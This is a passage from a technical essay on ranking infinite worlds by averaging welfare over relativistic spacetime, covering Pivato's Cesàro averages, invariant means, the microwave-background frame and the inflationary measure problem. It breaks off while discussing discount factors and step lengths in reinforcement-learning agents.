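1² + 10² + 2 × 1 × 10 × γ = 101 + 20γ,

where γ is the time-dilation factor of its ship in the traveller's frame. A region that extends to 20 years therefore contains the settlements whose ships have γ below about 15 in that frame. There are finitely many of these, and they are centred on the traveller's own velocity.

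If the traveller was moving neither right nor left, the two kinds of settlement balance at every stage. Suppose instead that she was moving right at half the speed of light. A light ray that goes neither right nor left in the original frame travels at 120 degrees to the rightward direction in her frame. Almost all the ships in a large region recede from her at close to the speed of light, equally in all directions. Those travelling within 120 degrees of rightward, which is three quarters of all directions, count as moving right in the original frame. The share of flourishing settlements in the first world therefore approaches 75 per cent, and its lead grows without limit. If she was moving left at the same speed, the share approaches 25 per cent and the other world's lead grows without limit.

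The case is an idealisation, because nobody could fuel infinitely many ships at a single event. Settlements that each launched further ships in all directions would be more realistic, and they too would spread over an ever wider range of velocities. In the idealised case, relativistic expansionism leaves the two worlds unranked. No transitive rule that satisfies Pareto over positions and treats all velocities alike can rank them either, for much the same reason that the right and left halves of the endless street are incomparable under shifts and reflections.

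## Averages over spacetime

We can average people's welfare over ever larger regions instead of adding it up. Suppose that on the endless street everyone to the right of house 0 has welfare 1 and everyone else has welfare 0. The average is 0.4998 among the 2,001 houses centred on house 0, and 0.5047 among the 2,001 centred on house 10. Both averages approach one half as we include more houses, so the choice of centre doesn't affect the limit. The Cesàro average of an infinite list of people is the limit of the average welfare of the first n people as n grows without bound. In *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, Pivato argues that we should rank infinite worlds by an average of this kind, extended from lists to spacetime.

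### The order of counting

An average over spacetime needs an order in which to count people, and counting outwards in a single frame doesn't work because the average depends on which frame is chosen. Suppose two planets pass each other at 0.8 of the speed of light, and from then on each has one life a year by its own clock. Each life is worth 1 on the first planet and 0 on the second. As with Erid, an expansionist region with a radius of 100 contains 100 lives from the planet at rest in the chosen frame and 46 from the other. The average is therefore 0.68 in the first planet's frame and 0.32 in the second's.

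Pivato's solution is to use many frames at once. We choose a centre c, a central frame ψ and a measure of the distance between frames. At stage r, we count everyone whose whole life lies within distance r of the centre in at least one frame that is within distance r of ψ. As r increases, both the ball and the set of frames grow. If N(r) is the number of people counted by stage r, and u gives each life a value, the spatiotemporal Cesàro average is the limit of

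(1/N(r)) × Σ u(life of person i)

as r grows without bound, where the sum runs over those N(r) people.

In the example, the set of frames soon includes the rest frames of both planets. Each life then enters the count at the stage given by its own planet's clock. By stage 100 there are 100 lives from each planet, and the average is 0.5 whichever planet's frame is central. The rule also gives the verdict Wilkinson wanted about Erid. Every Eridian has the same life, so the average is the same whether the planet stays or moves. The rule even ranks all four outcomes in the twin-paradox case equally, because a net loss of eight lives doesn't change an average over infinitely many lives.

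### Why the starting point drops out

Pivato places three conditions on the population. Mortality requires every life to enter the count at some stage, which rules out people who live for ever. Local finiteness requires each stage to contain only finitely many people. The most important condition is subexponential growth. For every fixed number R,

N(r + R) / N(r) → 1 as r grows.

If people live evenly throughout spacetime and we count them in one frame, N(r) grows as r⁴. Increasing r from 100 to 101 then adds 4 per cent to the count, and increasing it from 10,000 to 10,001 adds 0.04 per cent. A planet whose population doubles every century forever fails the condition, because about half of the people counted at any stage come from the last century.

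Slow average growth isn't enough. Suppose 2 people live 2 light-years away, 4 live 4 light-years away, 8 live 8 light-years away, and so on. The number of people within r light-years always stays roughly between r and 2r, but it doubles whenever r reaches a new crowd. *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* mistakenly treats bounds of this kind as sufficient.

Now suppose we change the centre and the central frame. Let R be the distance between the two centres or the distance between the two central frames, whichever is larger. Everyone counted by stage r from the old starting point is counted by stage r + R from the new one, and vice versa. The new count N′ therefore satisfies

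N(r − R) ≤ N′(r) ≤ N(r + R).

The two groups counted at stage r can differ only by people who enter the old count between stages r − R and r + R. Under subexponential growth, these people are a vanishing share of the total. If welfare is bounded, they can't affect the limit, so either both averages exist and are equal or neither exists.

This argument uses the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The inequality has to hold for distances between frames as well as between points.

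### Axioms for averaging

Pivato derives the rule from five axioms.

1. If some share of the population has better lives in one world, and everyone else has the same lives in both, that world is better. The share must not shrink to zero as we count more people.
2. The ranking is continuous.
3. People who have the same lives in both outcomes don't affect the comparison.
4. Rearranging people's lives makes no difference if the share of the first n people who move beyond place n tends to zero.
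5. People's locations matter only through the order in which we count them.

Mathematicians call the rearrangements in the fourth axiom Lévy permutations. Examples include moving everyone by at most 1,000 places and moving the nth person by up to √n places. Under the same conditions as before, changing the centre or central frame rearranges the list by a Lévy permutation, so this axiom makes the ranking independent of the observer.

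According to the theorem, a ranking of worlds satisfies the axioms exactly when it follows the Cesàro average of some continuous function u that assigns a value to every possible life. The theorem covers worlds in which the proportion of people with any reasonably simple property has a limit. The proof depends on an earlier theorem about ordered sequences from *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility* (Pivato, 2020).

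Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, derive the same average from different axioms, without assuming continuity. They rely mainly on periodic streams, in which a finite pattern repeats forever. If a constant stream of medium lives is exactly as good as a repeating stream with three good lives for every bad one, then the value of a medium life is three quarters of the way from the value of a bad life to that of a good one. Li and Wakker use comparisons like this to measure the value of every kind of life, and they use periodic streams to rank all other streams.

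Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, starts from the welfare of each generation. One set of axioms combines finite anonymity and continuity with three further conditions. The ranking of two streams must not change when we add the same amount to one generation's welfare in both. A stream must be better if every generation gains at least some fixed amount. Finally, suppose we replace the welfare of every generation after T with the average of the first T generations in each stream. If one stream is then at least as good as another for all large T, mean consistency requires the original stream to be at least as good too.

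The proof shows that we can move welfare between generations freely. Suppose two generations have welfare 7 and 3 in one stream and 6 and 4 in another, and the streams are otherwise identical. If we add 3 to the second generation in both, we get 7 and 6 in one stream and 6 and 7 in the other, which tie by finite anonymity, so the original streams must tie too. We can repeat this step to even out welfare within the first T generations, so only their average matters. Mean consistency extends the result to the whole stream.

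Neither of these results specifies how to order people in spacetime. Li and Wakker state that the average makes sense only where there is a natural order, as with generations. In spacetime, that order has to come from Pivato's growing balls and sets of frames.

### What an average leaves out

Saving a billion lives doesn't change the average over an infinite population. The averaging rule ranks every outcome that has an average, and does so continuously and without favouring anyone's place in the list. Diamond's theorem therefore implies that the rule can't satisfy strong Pareto.

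Bostrom argues that the importance of an act depends on the absolute difference it makes, not on its share of everything that happens. If a hundred thousand other planets had had holocausts of their own, the one on Earth would still have added an enormous amount of suffering. He makes this point about finite worlds, where averages and totals rank acts the same way if the population is fixed. In an infinite world, a finite change does not affect the average at all.

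Some changes that affect infinitely many people also leave the average unchanged. The endless clinic treats one patient a day, so the number of patients grows in proportion to r. If other people are spread evenly throughout spacetime, their number grows at least as fast as r⁴. The patients' share of the population then shrinks to zero as r grows, and the treatment that works nine times as often doesn't produce a higher average. So the rule can't rank the outcomes that motivated the use of positions unless the patients' share doesn't shrink to zero.

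We could break ties by adding up the differences, as the Sum Preorder does. Saving lives would then count again, but we would have to give up continuity, and the clinic's outcomes would still be unranked.

A defender could reply that the effects of our acts spread forever. In flat spacetime, the future light cone of an event fills about 9 per cent of a large ball around it, as measured in one frame, so an act that improved life throughout the cone could raise the average. But if inflationary cosmology is right and our causal future is finite, nothing we do can raise the average.

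Like other forms of average utilitarianism, the rule also gives no weight to the number of people. Critics object that such views can favor adding a few people with terrible lives over adding many with mediocre ones. Pivato replies in *Population ethics in an infinite universe* that in an infinite world this becomes a claim about proportions. The rule ranks a world where almost everyone has a good life and a tiny proportion have terrible ones above one where almost everyone has a mediocre life and a tiny proportion have good ones. Pivato doesn't find this obviously wrong.

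### Worlds without an average

Some lists have no Cesàro average. In an example from *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, the first person has welfare 0, and after that blocks of 1s and −1s alternate. One person with 1 is followed by one with −1, then two with 1 by two with −1, then four with 1 by four with −1, and the blocks go on doubling in length.

The average is 0 after 3, 7 and 15 people, and at the end of every later block of −1s. Between these points it peaks, at 2/5 after 5 people and 4/11 after 11, and the peaks approach 1/3, so the average never converges.

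Pivato's theorem does not cover such worlds. According to Nakamura, Pivato and Fleurbaey acknowledge this restriction as a shortcoming in a later survey, *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024). Nakamura extends the ranking to all bounded streams. If adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison never changes the result, a stream's value must lie between the lowest and highest levels to which its running average keeps returning. In the example, any value from 0 to 1/3 is possible.

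Nakamura uses the axiom of choice to prove that such a ranking exists. Dependent choice wouldn't be enough, because the values are special cases of Banach limits, a kind of average that stays the same when we shift a stream by one generation. Nobody can prove that Banach limits exist from the standard axioms of set theory with dependent choice in place of the axiom of choice.

If we require additivity only when one generation's welfare changes, we can write down a formula. For instance, we can discount future welfare, scale the weights to add up to 1, and take the lowest level the result keeps approaching as the discount rate falls to zero. If a stream has a Cesàro average, this formula gives that average.

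### The conflict with Weak Pareto

If the nth person on a list gains 1/n, everyone is better off. But the average gain of the first n people tends to zero as n grows, so the Cesàro average doesn't change. Ranking worlds by this average therefore violates even Weak Pareto, under which a world is better if everyone in it is better off.

Proposition 4.1 of *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* shows that the conflict extends beyond averages to any transitive ranking that depends only on the list of welfare levels, ordered by distance from a starting point, and that gives the same verdict from every starting point.

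Imagine four worlds, each an endless line of positions. World A has a person at every ninth position, and the person at position 9n has welfare 4n. World B is the same as A, except that everyone is three positions further left and has 1 less welfare. World C differs from B in the same way. World A⁺ has people at the same positions as A, but each has 1 more welfare. We compare the worlds in pairs, choosing a convenient starting point for each comparison.

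| Starting point | One world | Other world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 0, 4, −4, 8, −8, … | B: −1, 3, −5, 7, −9, … |
| −2 | B: −1, 3, −5, 7, −9, … | C: −2, 2, −6, 6, −10, … |
| −5 | C: −2, 2, −6, 6, −10, … | A⁺: −3, 1, −7, 5, −11, … |

In each row, every number in the first list is 1 higher than the corresponding number in the second. By Weak Pareto, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A⁺, so A is better than A⁺. But everyone in A⁺ is better off than the person at the same position in A, so A⁺ is better than A. Therefore, no ranking can satisfy all the conditions.

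The proof depends only on the order of the welfare levels, so we can place them all between 0 and 1. All four worlds then have the same Cesàro average. The construction needs an infinite sequence of welfare levels, so it is impossible if there are only finitely many. Li and Wakker point out that averaging satisfies Weak Pareto whenever there is a smallest possible difference between levels, since everyone who gains then gains at least that much.

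Pivato also doubts that Weak Pareto makes sense as a principle about the same people in two worlds. In *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, he argues that someone in another world with the same name, location and genes might not be the same person in any way that matters if the two had led completely different lives. He acknowledges that philosophers who identify people across worlds, such as Askell, may reject his conclusion. His doubt is reasonable when the worlds have different histories, but it is hard to apply when the only difference in people's lives is a small benefit to everyone.

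### The case against value density

One might instead divide the total value in a ball by the ball's volume and take the limit as the ball grows. This limit is the value density. Unlike the Cesàro average, it depends on how closely people are packed, so a world crowded with lives barely worth living can be better than a sparser world of excellent lives.

An appendix to *Population ethics in an infinite universe* raises further objections. If there are only finitely many people, the value density is zero however good or bad their lives are. It is also zero if infinitely many people all live on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. If the universe expands forever and life requires matter, the density of people falls towards zero. The ball also expands in time, so it eventually consists mostly of the nearly empty far future, and the value density is again zero.

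A deeper problem comes from general relativity, where the distribution of matter and energy determines volumes. Two universes could contain the same lives at corresponding points but have different volumes because their lifeless matter differs. The same change might then raise the value density in one universe and lower it in the other.

Averaging over people avoids the division by volume, so it can distinguish good lives from bad ones on a flat sheet or in an expanding universe. But it still depends on geometry, because distances determine the order in which people are counted. In hyperbolic space, for example, the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius. An evenly spread population would violate the subexponential growth condition, and the average could depend on where the ball is centred.

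### The distance between frames

To apply the lemma to boosts, we need a distance between frames. *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* proposes the square root of the kinetic energy that a unit mass at rest in one frame has in the other. With the speed of light equal to 1, this is

δ = √(γ − 1).

The following new, unpublished calculation shows that δ violates the triangle inequality, although Pivato says it is easy to verify that δ is a distance.

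For a boost of 0.6, γ is 1.25 and δ is 0.5. Two such boosts in the same direction combine into a boost of about 0.88, for which γ is 2.125 and δ is √1.125, or about 1.061. The two separate values of δ add up to only 1, so δ violates the triangle inequality. The same happens with any two boosts in the same direction. In Newton's physics, δ is proportional to the relative speed, so the triangle inequality holds.

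The failure undermines the lemma because frames within δ = 100 of one frame can be as far as 141 from a second frame that moves at 0.6 relative to the first, while the proof allows for at most 100.5.

The average can also change with the choice of central frame. Suppose each life is a single event, as in the proof of Proposition 4.1, and lives are scattered randomly but evenly throughout the future light cone of the centre. Lives to the right of the centre are worth 1 and lives to the left are worth 0. With δ as the distance, N(r) grows as r⁸, so the population meets all three of Pivato's conditions. If the central frame is at rest, the average is 0.5. If it moves right at half the speed of light, the average is 0.75, because most of the lives counted at late stages are close to the edge of the light cone, and three quarters of the directions in the moving frame are rightward in the original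 one, as with the settlement ships.

A true distance is available. The rapidity of a boost is η = artanh v, and rapidities in the same direction add up. A boost of 0.6 has rapidity 0.693, and two of them have rapidity 1.386. But rapidity makes the count grow too fast. At a distance D from the centre, near the light cone, stage r covers a shell about r²/D thick. The area of the shell grows as D², so the volume out to D grows as r²D². The fastest frames at stage r extend the region to a distance proportional to re^r. In three dimensions of space, the count therefore grows as

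N(r) ∝ r⁴e^(2r).

Each increase of 1 in r multiplies the count by about 7.4, so its growth is not subexponential. With only one dimension of space, the count would grow as r³, which is subexponential.

No other distance that depends only on relative velocity solves this problem. By the triangle inequality, n successive boosts of 0.6 lead to a frame at most n times as far away as a single boost does. The largest rapidity at stage r therefore grows at least in proportion to r, which again makes the count grow exponentially.

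Because real lives last for some time, the count grows more slowly. If all people are at rest relative to each other and live for at least a year, the outer parts of the region are too thin to contain a whole life. The count then grows only as r⁶, and all central frames give the same average. But about three quarters of the people counted at late stages have lives that cross the light cone of the event where all the frames have their origin. If we move that event by many lifetimes, we count mostly different people, so the average can change. The lemma allows us to move the centre within each frame's coordinates, which is different from moving this event.

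The method works for finitely many planets that each move at a constant velocity. At late stages, we count the lives on each planet by that planet's own clock, apart from a fixed delay, so the average is the same in every frame and for every starting event.

This check doesn't affect the theorem about ordered lists. But to apply the theorem to boosts, we need either a restriction on the population or another argument for frame independence. Pivato doesn't appear to have published a correction or reply on this point.

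## Whether symmetry or the contents of the universe can fix a frame

Pivato's averages depend on how one measures the distance between frames, and no distance based on relative velocity works for every population. Some other way of averaging might still treat all frames alike, and mathematicians have a general test for whether one exists.

### Invariant means

Suppose a world has a bounded level of welfare V(x) at each spacetime point. A mean on spacetime is a rule that assigns every such pattern V an average m(V) and meets three conditions. A pattern that equals 1 everywhere has average 1. A pattern that is never negative has an average of at least 0. The average is also linear, so m(aV + bW) = a·m(V) + b·m(W) for any constants a and b. If a pattern is 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, its average is the share of spacetime that the region fills.

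A mean is invariant under a group of transformations if moving a pattern by any of them leaves its average unchanged. A group is amenable if it has an invariant mean on itself, where a pattern assigns a number to each transformation in the group. John von Neumann introduced the idea in 1929, and Mahlon Day coined the English name in 1949, apparently as a pun on "mean". An amenable group also has an invariant mean on any space it acts on. To average a pattern on the space, we choose one point, assign each transformation the pattern's value at the point's new position, and average those values with the group's mean.

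Translations of a line form an amenable group. To see why, take the average of V from −n to n, where V lies between −1 and 1. Shifting the pattern by a distance s replaces only a stretch of length s at each end, so the average changes by at most s/n. For a shift of 10 and n = 1,000, this bound is 0.01, and it approaches zero as n grows. Some patterns, like the alternating blocks, have no Cesàro average, but the axiom of choice guarantees that a consistent set of values exists for them. Translations of spacetime also form an amenable group, because they commute and the Markov–Kakutani fixed-point theorem implies that every commutative group is amenable.

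We can also include rotations, although they don't commute, by averaging over large balls in a single frame. A rotation about the centre maps the ball onto itself, and a shift replaces only a thin layer at the surface. This works because we consider only measurable patterns. Without that restriction, no mean would be invariant even under just rotations and translations, for the same reason that the Banach–Tarski paradox lets us cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two copies of it.

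Boosts are different because they change the shape of the ball. In one space dimension, a boost of 0.6 times the speed of light turns a disc into an ellipse twice as long and half as wide. The disc and the ellipse overlap in 59 per cent of their area, whatever the disc's size.

### Why boosts rule out an invariant mean

In three space dimensions, standard results show that no mean is invariant under all translations, rotations and boosts. The failure of averaging over balls doesn't establish this on its own, because another method could still have worked.

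Suppose there were such a mean. Choose an event O and consider the rays that leave it in every direction of four-dimensional spacetime. The mean assigns each set of rays the share of spacetime that lies on them. O itself has share 0, because translations can move it to any number of other points, which must all have the same share. By the Riesz representation theorem, the averages of continuous functions on the sphere of directions come from an ordinary probability distribution. Boosts and rotations about O must leave this distribution unchanged.

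Each boost of 0.6 along the x-axis doubles t + x, halves t − x and leaves y and z unchanged. A ray through the point with t + x = 1, t − x = 1 and y = 1 passes, after ten such boosts, through the point with t + x = 1,024, t − x = 0.001 and y = 1. The ray is then almost exactly a light ray along the x-axis. With repeated boosts, every ray with t + x ≠ 0 approaches such a light ray. A ray with t + x = 0 either is already a light ray along the x-axis or approaches a ray with t = x = 0. The boost doesn't move light rays along the x-axis or rays with t = x = 0.

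So repeated boosts carry every ray towards a fixed ray. If any probability lay on other rays, the boosts would move it towards the fixed ones and change the distribution, so all of the probability must already lie on fixed rays. Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem makes this step rigorous. The same argument applies to boosts along y and z.

| Direction of the boosts | Rays that stay fixed |
|---|---|
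| x | light rays along the x-axis, and rays with t = x = 0 |
| y | light rays along the y-axis, and rays with t = y = 0 |
| z | light rays along the z-axis, and rays with t = z = 0 |

The rays in each row must have all of the probability, so the rays common to all three rows must have it too. The first two rows share only the rays along the z-axis, where t = x = y = 0, and boosts along z move those. No ray is common to all three rows, so neither the distribution nor the mean can exist.

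With only one dimension of space, all boosts are along x, the probability can be concentrated on the light rays, and an invariant mean exists. We can average over large discs in each frame, then average the results over all frames with rapidities between −k and k. Because rapidities along a line add, a further boost shifts this range, and the effect on the average vanishes as k grows. In three dimensions, the velocities within a given rapidity fill a volume that eventually grows about sevenfold with each unit of rapidity. A boost then replaces a large share of the frames, so this averaging fails, just as Pivato's condition on populations failed under exponential growth.

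Even in one dimension, invariance doesn't single out one mean. Averaging over rapidities from 0 to k is just as invariant as averaging from −k to k, but it gives almost all its weight to frames moving in one direction at nearly the speed of light. If life is good in the right half of O's future light cone and bad in the left half, the whole cone can count as good under one invariant mean and bad under another.

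In three dimensions, a rule that averages welfare over spacetime must favour a velocity, leave some patterns of welfare without an average, or allow the score for two improvements together to differ from the sum of their separate scores. A pattern might lack an average if, for example, settlements flourish only when their ships travelled to the right. A rule of the third kind could score each pattern by its lowest average in any frame. This score is invariant, but suppose an agent can improve the right half of a future light cone, the left half or both. In frames that move left at close to the speed of light, the right half fills almost none of the cone, so improving it alone scores 0. Improving only the left half also scores 0, because of frames that move right. Improving both scores 0.09, because the whole cone fills about 9 per cent of spacetime in every frame. The agent would therefore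 have good reason to improve both halves but no reason to improve just one.

### Events scattered at random

If symmetry can't fix a frame, the contents of the world might. The simplest case is a world whose events lie at random points with the same average density everywhere. In *Discreteness without symmetry breaking*, Bombelli, Henson and Sorkin (2006) proved that such a scatter picks out no frame. They were studying causal set theory, an approach to quantum gravity in which spacetime consists of separate elements, and wanted to know whether this discreteness would break Lorentz invariance.

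The scatter is a Poisson process. If the density is ρ, a region of volume V contains exactly n points with probability

P(n) = (ρV)ⁿ e^(−ρV) / n!.

The process depends only on volume, which boosts preserve, so it favours no frame. But a single outcome might still favour one, just as a wheel of fortune stops at one position even though every position is equally likely.

Suppose we have a rule that assigns a velocity to each scatter. To make sure the velocity comes from the scatter, Bombelli and colleagues require that if we boost the scatter, the rule gives the boosted velocity. This excludes any rule that assigns the same velocity to every scatter. Because the scatter is random, a rule that meets the requirement would give a random velocity, with a probability distribution that boosts leave unchanged.

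No such distribution exists. Suppose the velocity has a 1 per cent chance of lying in some small range. Some boost moves this range so that it no longer overlaps its original position, and repeating that boost gives 101 ranges that don't overlap. Because boosts leave the distribution unchanged, each range has the same 1 per cent chance, so the total is 101 per cent, which is impossible. Unlike the argument about means, this argument also works in one space dimension, because the probability can't sit on light rays when all the velocities are below the speed of light.

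In ordinary space, a random scatter of points picks out a direction from any given point, the direction of its nearest neighbour. This fails in spacetime because no point has a nearest neighbour. The region within any interval of a point, however small, has infinite volume, so with probability 1 it contains another scattered point. Therefore, even an agent who starts from its own location can't use the scatter to define a frame.

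*Symmetry-breaking and zero-one laws* (Dowker and Sorkin, 2019) showed that a scatter can't define a direction of time either. Suppose a scatter has probability p of favouring one direction. Whether it does depends on the scatter as a whole, so shifting the scatter doesn't change the answer. We can estimate the answer as accurately as we like from a large enough bounded region, or from a distant region of the same size and shape. The two regions are independent, so p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. By symmetry the opposite direction also has probability p, so p can't exceed one half and must be 0.

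In *Are There Testable Discrete Poincaré Invariant Physical Theories?* (2018), Adrian Kent disputed what the original theorem shows. According to Dowker and Sorkin, he thinks one must also show that a scatter breaks no symmetry when combined with further data. For example, a scatter may determine a direction in space once we supply a velocity. Dowker and Sorkin reply that this extra information isn't in the scatter. An objective that starts from the agent's velocity also uses this extra information, and its verdicts can change when she accelerates.

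Strictly, the theorems apply only to flat spacetime without a boundary. The shape of a finite region can define a frame even if its contents don't. Dowker and Sorkin suggest finding the two points in the region whose double light cone has the largest volume, and using the constant velocity needed to travel from one to the other. So if an objective covers a finite region, the region's boundary can fix a frame for it.

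### Cosmic time and the microwave background

Neighbouring galaxies in the real universe move slowly relative to each other, rather than at velocities scattered over the whole possible range. Matter is also nearly uniform on the largest scales, so cosmologists idealise it as a smooth fluid that expands with the universe. Cosmic time is the time shown by clocks that have moved with this fluid since the Big Bang, and it is now about 13.8 billion years. Events in distant galaxies count as simultaneous if such clocks show the same time when they happen. *A Critical Look at the Standard Cosmological Picture* discusses the assumption behind this scheme, Weyl's postulate of a cosmic rest-frame.

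We can measure our motion relative to this fluid from the microwave background, which is light from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. The background is about 3.4 thousandths of a degree warmer than average in one direction and cooler by the same amount in the opposite one, because the Solar System moves through it at about 370 kilometres per second, or 0.12 per cent of the speed of light. For an event 50 light-years away in the direction of this motion, dates in the Solar System's frame and the background's frame differ by about 23 days.

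This would resolve the disagreement about discounting between the agent and the traveller who passes her. The order of their two benefits reverses only at 2 per cent of the speed of light relative to the agent. The background's frame moves more slowly than that, so A comes first in it, as it does for the agent.

Cosmic time isn't a reference frame in the sense used so far. Galaxies at rest relative to their local background still recede from each other, so each place has a rest frame but no single frame covers them all. The philosopher Hugh Mellor, crediting the astronomer Martin Rees, argued in 1998 that cosmology treats the expansion uniformly and so yields no privileged frame. This is a smaller problem for an aggregative objective than it was in Mellor's debate about whether there is an objective present, because the aggregative objective only needs a date for each event, and cosmic time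 gives one wherever matter is spread smoothly enough.

A more serious objection is that the choice is morally arbitrary. Wilkinson holds that "there is no non-arbitrary way to specify absolute rest", because no experiment distinguishes one constant velocity from another. Measuring the cosmic microwave background doesn't refute this, because it only shows how fast we move relative to that radiation, much as looking out of a train window shows how fast we move relative to the ground.

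It is hard to see why that speed should affect the value of anyone's life. Suppose Erid is moving at 370 kilometres per second relative to the background, and a visitor brings it to rest. If we use the background's frame for expansionism and ignore the expansion of the universe, the outcome with the visit is ahead by one life after about 660,000 years, and its lead keeps growing, even though the visit makes no Eridian better off.

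The main reply is that an objective may refer to physical facts. Everyone who uses the rest frame of the microwave background reaches the same verdict, as with Earth time. This rule also passes Bombelli and colleagues' test, because boosting the whole history would also boost the background. *Population ethics in an infinite universe* likewise allows the link between frames and spacetime to depend on the distribution of mass and energy, as general relativity requires.

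Once we decide to use the background, symmetry helps narrow the choice of frame. The background looks almost the same in all directions in its own rest frame. If it were exactly the same, a rotation could change the velocity of any frame moving relative to it without changing the background. A rule that passed the test could therefore choose only the rest frame.

The background also has a practical advantage over, say, the average velocity of everyone who will ever live. An agent who launched enough settlers could change that average, and so change the frame in which we judge the launch. She can't change the background in her past, so we can judge all her options in the same frame.

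None of this shows that the background is relevant to value. Its frame is easier to justify for measuring how long lives last. We move at 370 kilometres per second relative to the background, which slows clocks by less than one part in a million, so cosmic time almost matches the proper time of people on planets like ours. But this justification relies on proper time, which we could use directly. Proper time also doesn't tell us in what order to add up distant events.

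### The measure problem of eternal inflation

Cosmologists face a version of this problem. In many models of inflation, the rapid expansion of the early universe always continues somewhere. Regions where it stops become "pocket universes", and infinitely many of them eventually form. If infinitely many observers see one thing and infinitely many see another, counting them doesn't give the probability of seeing the first. Finding a rule that does is called the measure problem.

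General relativity allows different ways of slicing spacetime into moments. As *Inflationary Cosmology after Planck 2013* (2014) points out, this creates an ambiguity in a natural approach, which is to count everything that happens before a cutoff time, work out the proportions, and let the cutoff go to infinity.

One might hope that the choice of slicing stops mattering as the cutoff gets later, but exponential growth prevents this. As *Self-Organised Localisation* (2021) notes, a region that inflates at rate H has a volume proportional to e^(3Ht). Lengths grow by a factor of e in one Hubble time, 1/H, and volumes by a factor of e³, or about 20. The share of all the spacetime volume before the cutoff that lies in the last Hubble time is

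1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.95.

This share stays the same however late the cutoff is. Suppose half of the regions contain good lives and half contain bad ones, and we move the cutoff one Hubble time earlier in the good regions only. The good regions' share of the total then drops from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent and remains there for all later cutoffs. An average over lives in such a universe would depend on the clock in the same way.

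The proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs illustrate how much the choice of clock matters. The proper-time cutoff measures time in seconds along paths that start from some initial surface. The scale-factor cutoff measures time by how many times lengths have grown by a factor of e along each path, so t = ln a, where a is the expansion factor. *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013) stresses that both weight volume in the same way and differ only in the time coordinate.

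| | Proper-time cutoff | Scale-factor cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| What the clock counts | seconds | growth by factors of e |
| Time in which total volume multiplies by e | perhaps 10⁻³⁸ seconds | roughly the Hubble time |
| Main difficulties | almost all universes are extremely young | no clear time where space isn't expanding; Boltzmann brains |

The proper-time cutoff leads to the youngness paradox. The fastest-inflating regions dominate, and *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) puts the timescale of their growth at 10⁻³⁸ seconds, so universes that begin one second later are more numerous by a factor of about e to the power 10³⁸. Almost every observer should therefore live in a universe that is as young as possible, which would make it much hotter than ours. Max Tegmark calculated that the chance of seeing a microwave background below 3 kelvin,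 as we do, would be 10 to the power −10⁵⁶.

*Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010) treats the cutoff as an event that observers could encounter. With the proper-time cutoff, time would almost certainly end within the next second.

The scale-factor cutoff makes the bias towards young universes too small to detect. But its clock is unreliable where space stops expanding, such as in the dark matter halos around galaxies, and runs backwards where space collapses. The usual remedy is to count the whole future of a region once it starts to contract. According to *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2019), this favours universes with a negative cosmological constant, which eventually collapse, although the constant we observe is positive. That paper instead bases the cutoff on spacetime volume, while *New Scale Factor Measure* (2012) redefines the scale-factor parameter so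 that collapsing regions need no separate rule.

The other difficulty involves Boltzmann brains, which form by chance in nearly empty space and might outnumber ordinary observers. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) considers a family of clocks under which a region's volume grows by

e^(3H^β Δt_β)

during an interval Δt_β. Proper time corresponds to β = 1 and scale-factor time to β = 0. If β is even slightly above 0, fast inflation has an exponential advantage in the long run. If β is slightly below 0, slow expansion has the advantage, and old, nearly empty regions dominate. Scale-factor time sits exactly on the boundary, and the paper notes that a pessimist may find such sensitivity to the choice of clock unphysical.

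Physicists can test their clocks against observation. They rejected the simple proper-time cutoff because it predicts that we should live in an extremely young, hot universe, and we don't. We can't test the clock in an objective this way, because two objectives with different clocks can agree on everything anyone will ever observe. We can only compare them with our judgements about cases like Erid.

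### Weighting frames by simplicity

Instead of choosing one frame, we could use them all and give simpler frames more weight. Commenters on the puzzle about the two brain implants have suggested this. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a frame is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it. If U_φ is a history's score in frame φ, its overall score is

U = Σ 2^(−K(φ)) U_φ,

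where the sum runs over all frames that a program can describe. Each extra bit halves a frame's weight. With a suitable way of encoding programs, the weights add up to at most 1, so the sum converges whenever the scores stay within fixed limits.

This weighting can't treat all velocities alike, because no probability distribution over velocities is unchanged by boosts. It favours velocities that are easy to describe, and which ones are easy to describe depends on the coordinates used. The agent and the traveller would each give more weight to her own frame, because it has velocity 0 in her own coordinates and so has a short description.

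The programming language matters too, because switching languages can change the length of a description by up to some fixed number of bits, and even one bit can change which option wins. Suppose only the agent's frame and the traveller's frame count in the earlier comparison of two discounted benefits. Benefit A wins if the agent's frame has more than 80.4 per cent of the weight. If the traveller's frame takes two more bits to describe than the agent's, the agent's frame has 80 per cent and B wins narrowly. If it takes three more bits, the agent's frame has 89 per cent and A wins.

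Describing frames by physical objects would remove the dependence on the agent's coordinates. The rest frame of the microwave background might then have one of the shortest descriptions, and so a large share of the weight. But so might the rest frame of the Milky Way, and their relative weights would still depend on the language used to describe them.

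## Time steps, discount factors and clocks in AI agents

Engineers who train AI agents rarely have to think about reference frames, but they do have to choose a clock, and it usually counts steps. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in a series of steps and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so that it collects more reward. If r_k is the reward k steps from now, the usual measure of success is the discounted return

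R = Σ γ^k r_k,

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. (The time-dilation factor of earlier sections has the same symbol, but in this section γ always means the discount factor.)

### Discounting by the step

A discount factor applies per step, so the weight of a reward a given number of seconds away depends on how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99 and one step a second, a reward 60 seconds away has weight 0.99^60 = 0.547. With the same γ and ten steps a second, that reward is 600 steps away and has weight 0.0024. Suppose the agent can have one unit of reward in 10 seconds or two units in 60 seconds. At one step a second, the options are worth 0.90 and 1.09, so it should choose the two units. At ten steps a second, they are worth 0.366 and 0.005, so it should choose the single unit.

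We can remove this dependence by fixing a discount rate ρ per second and calculating the factor for each step length Δt:

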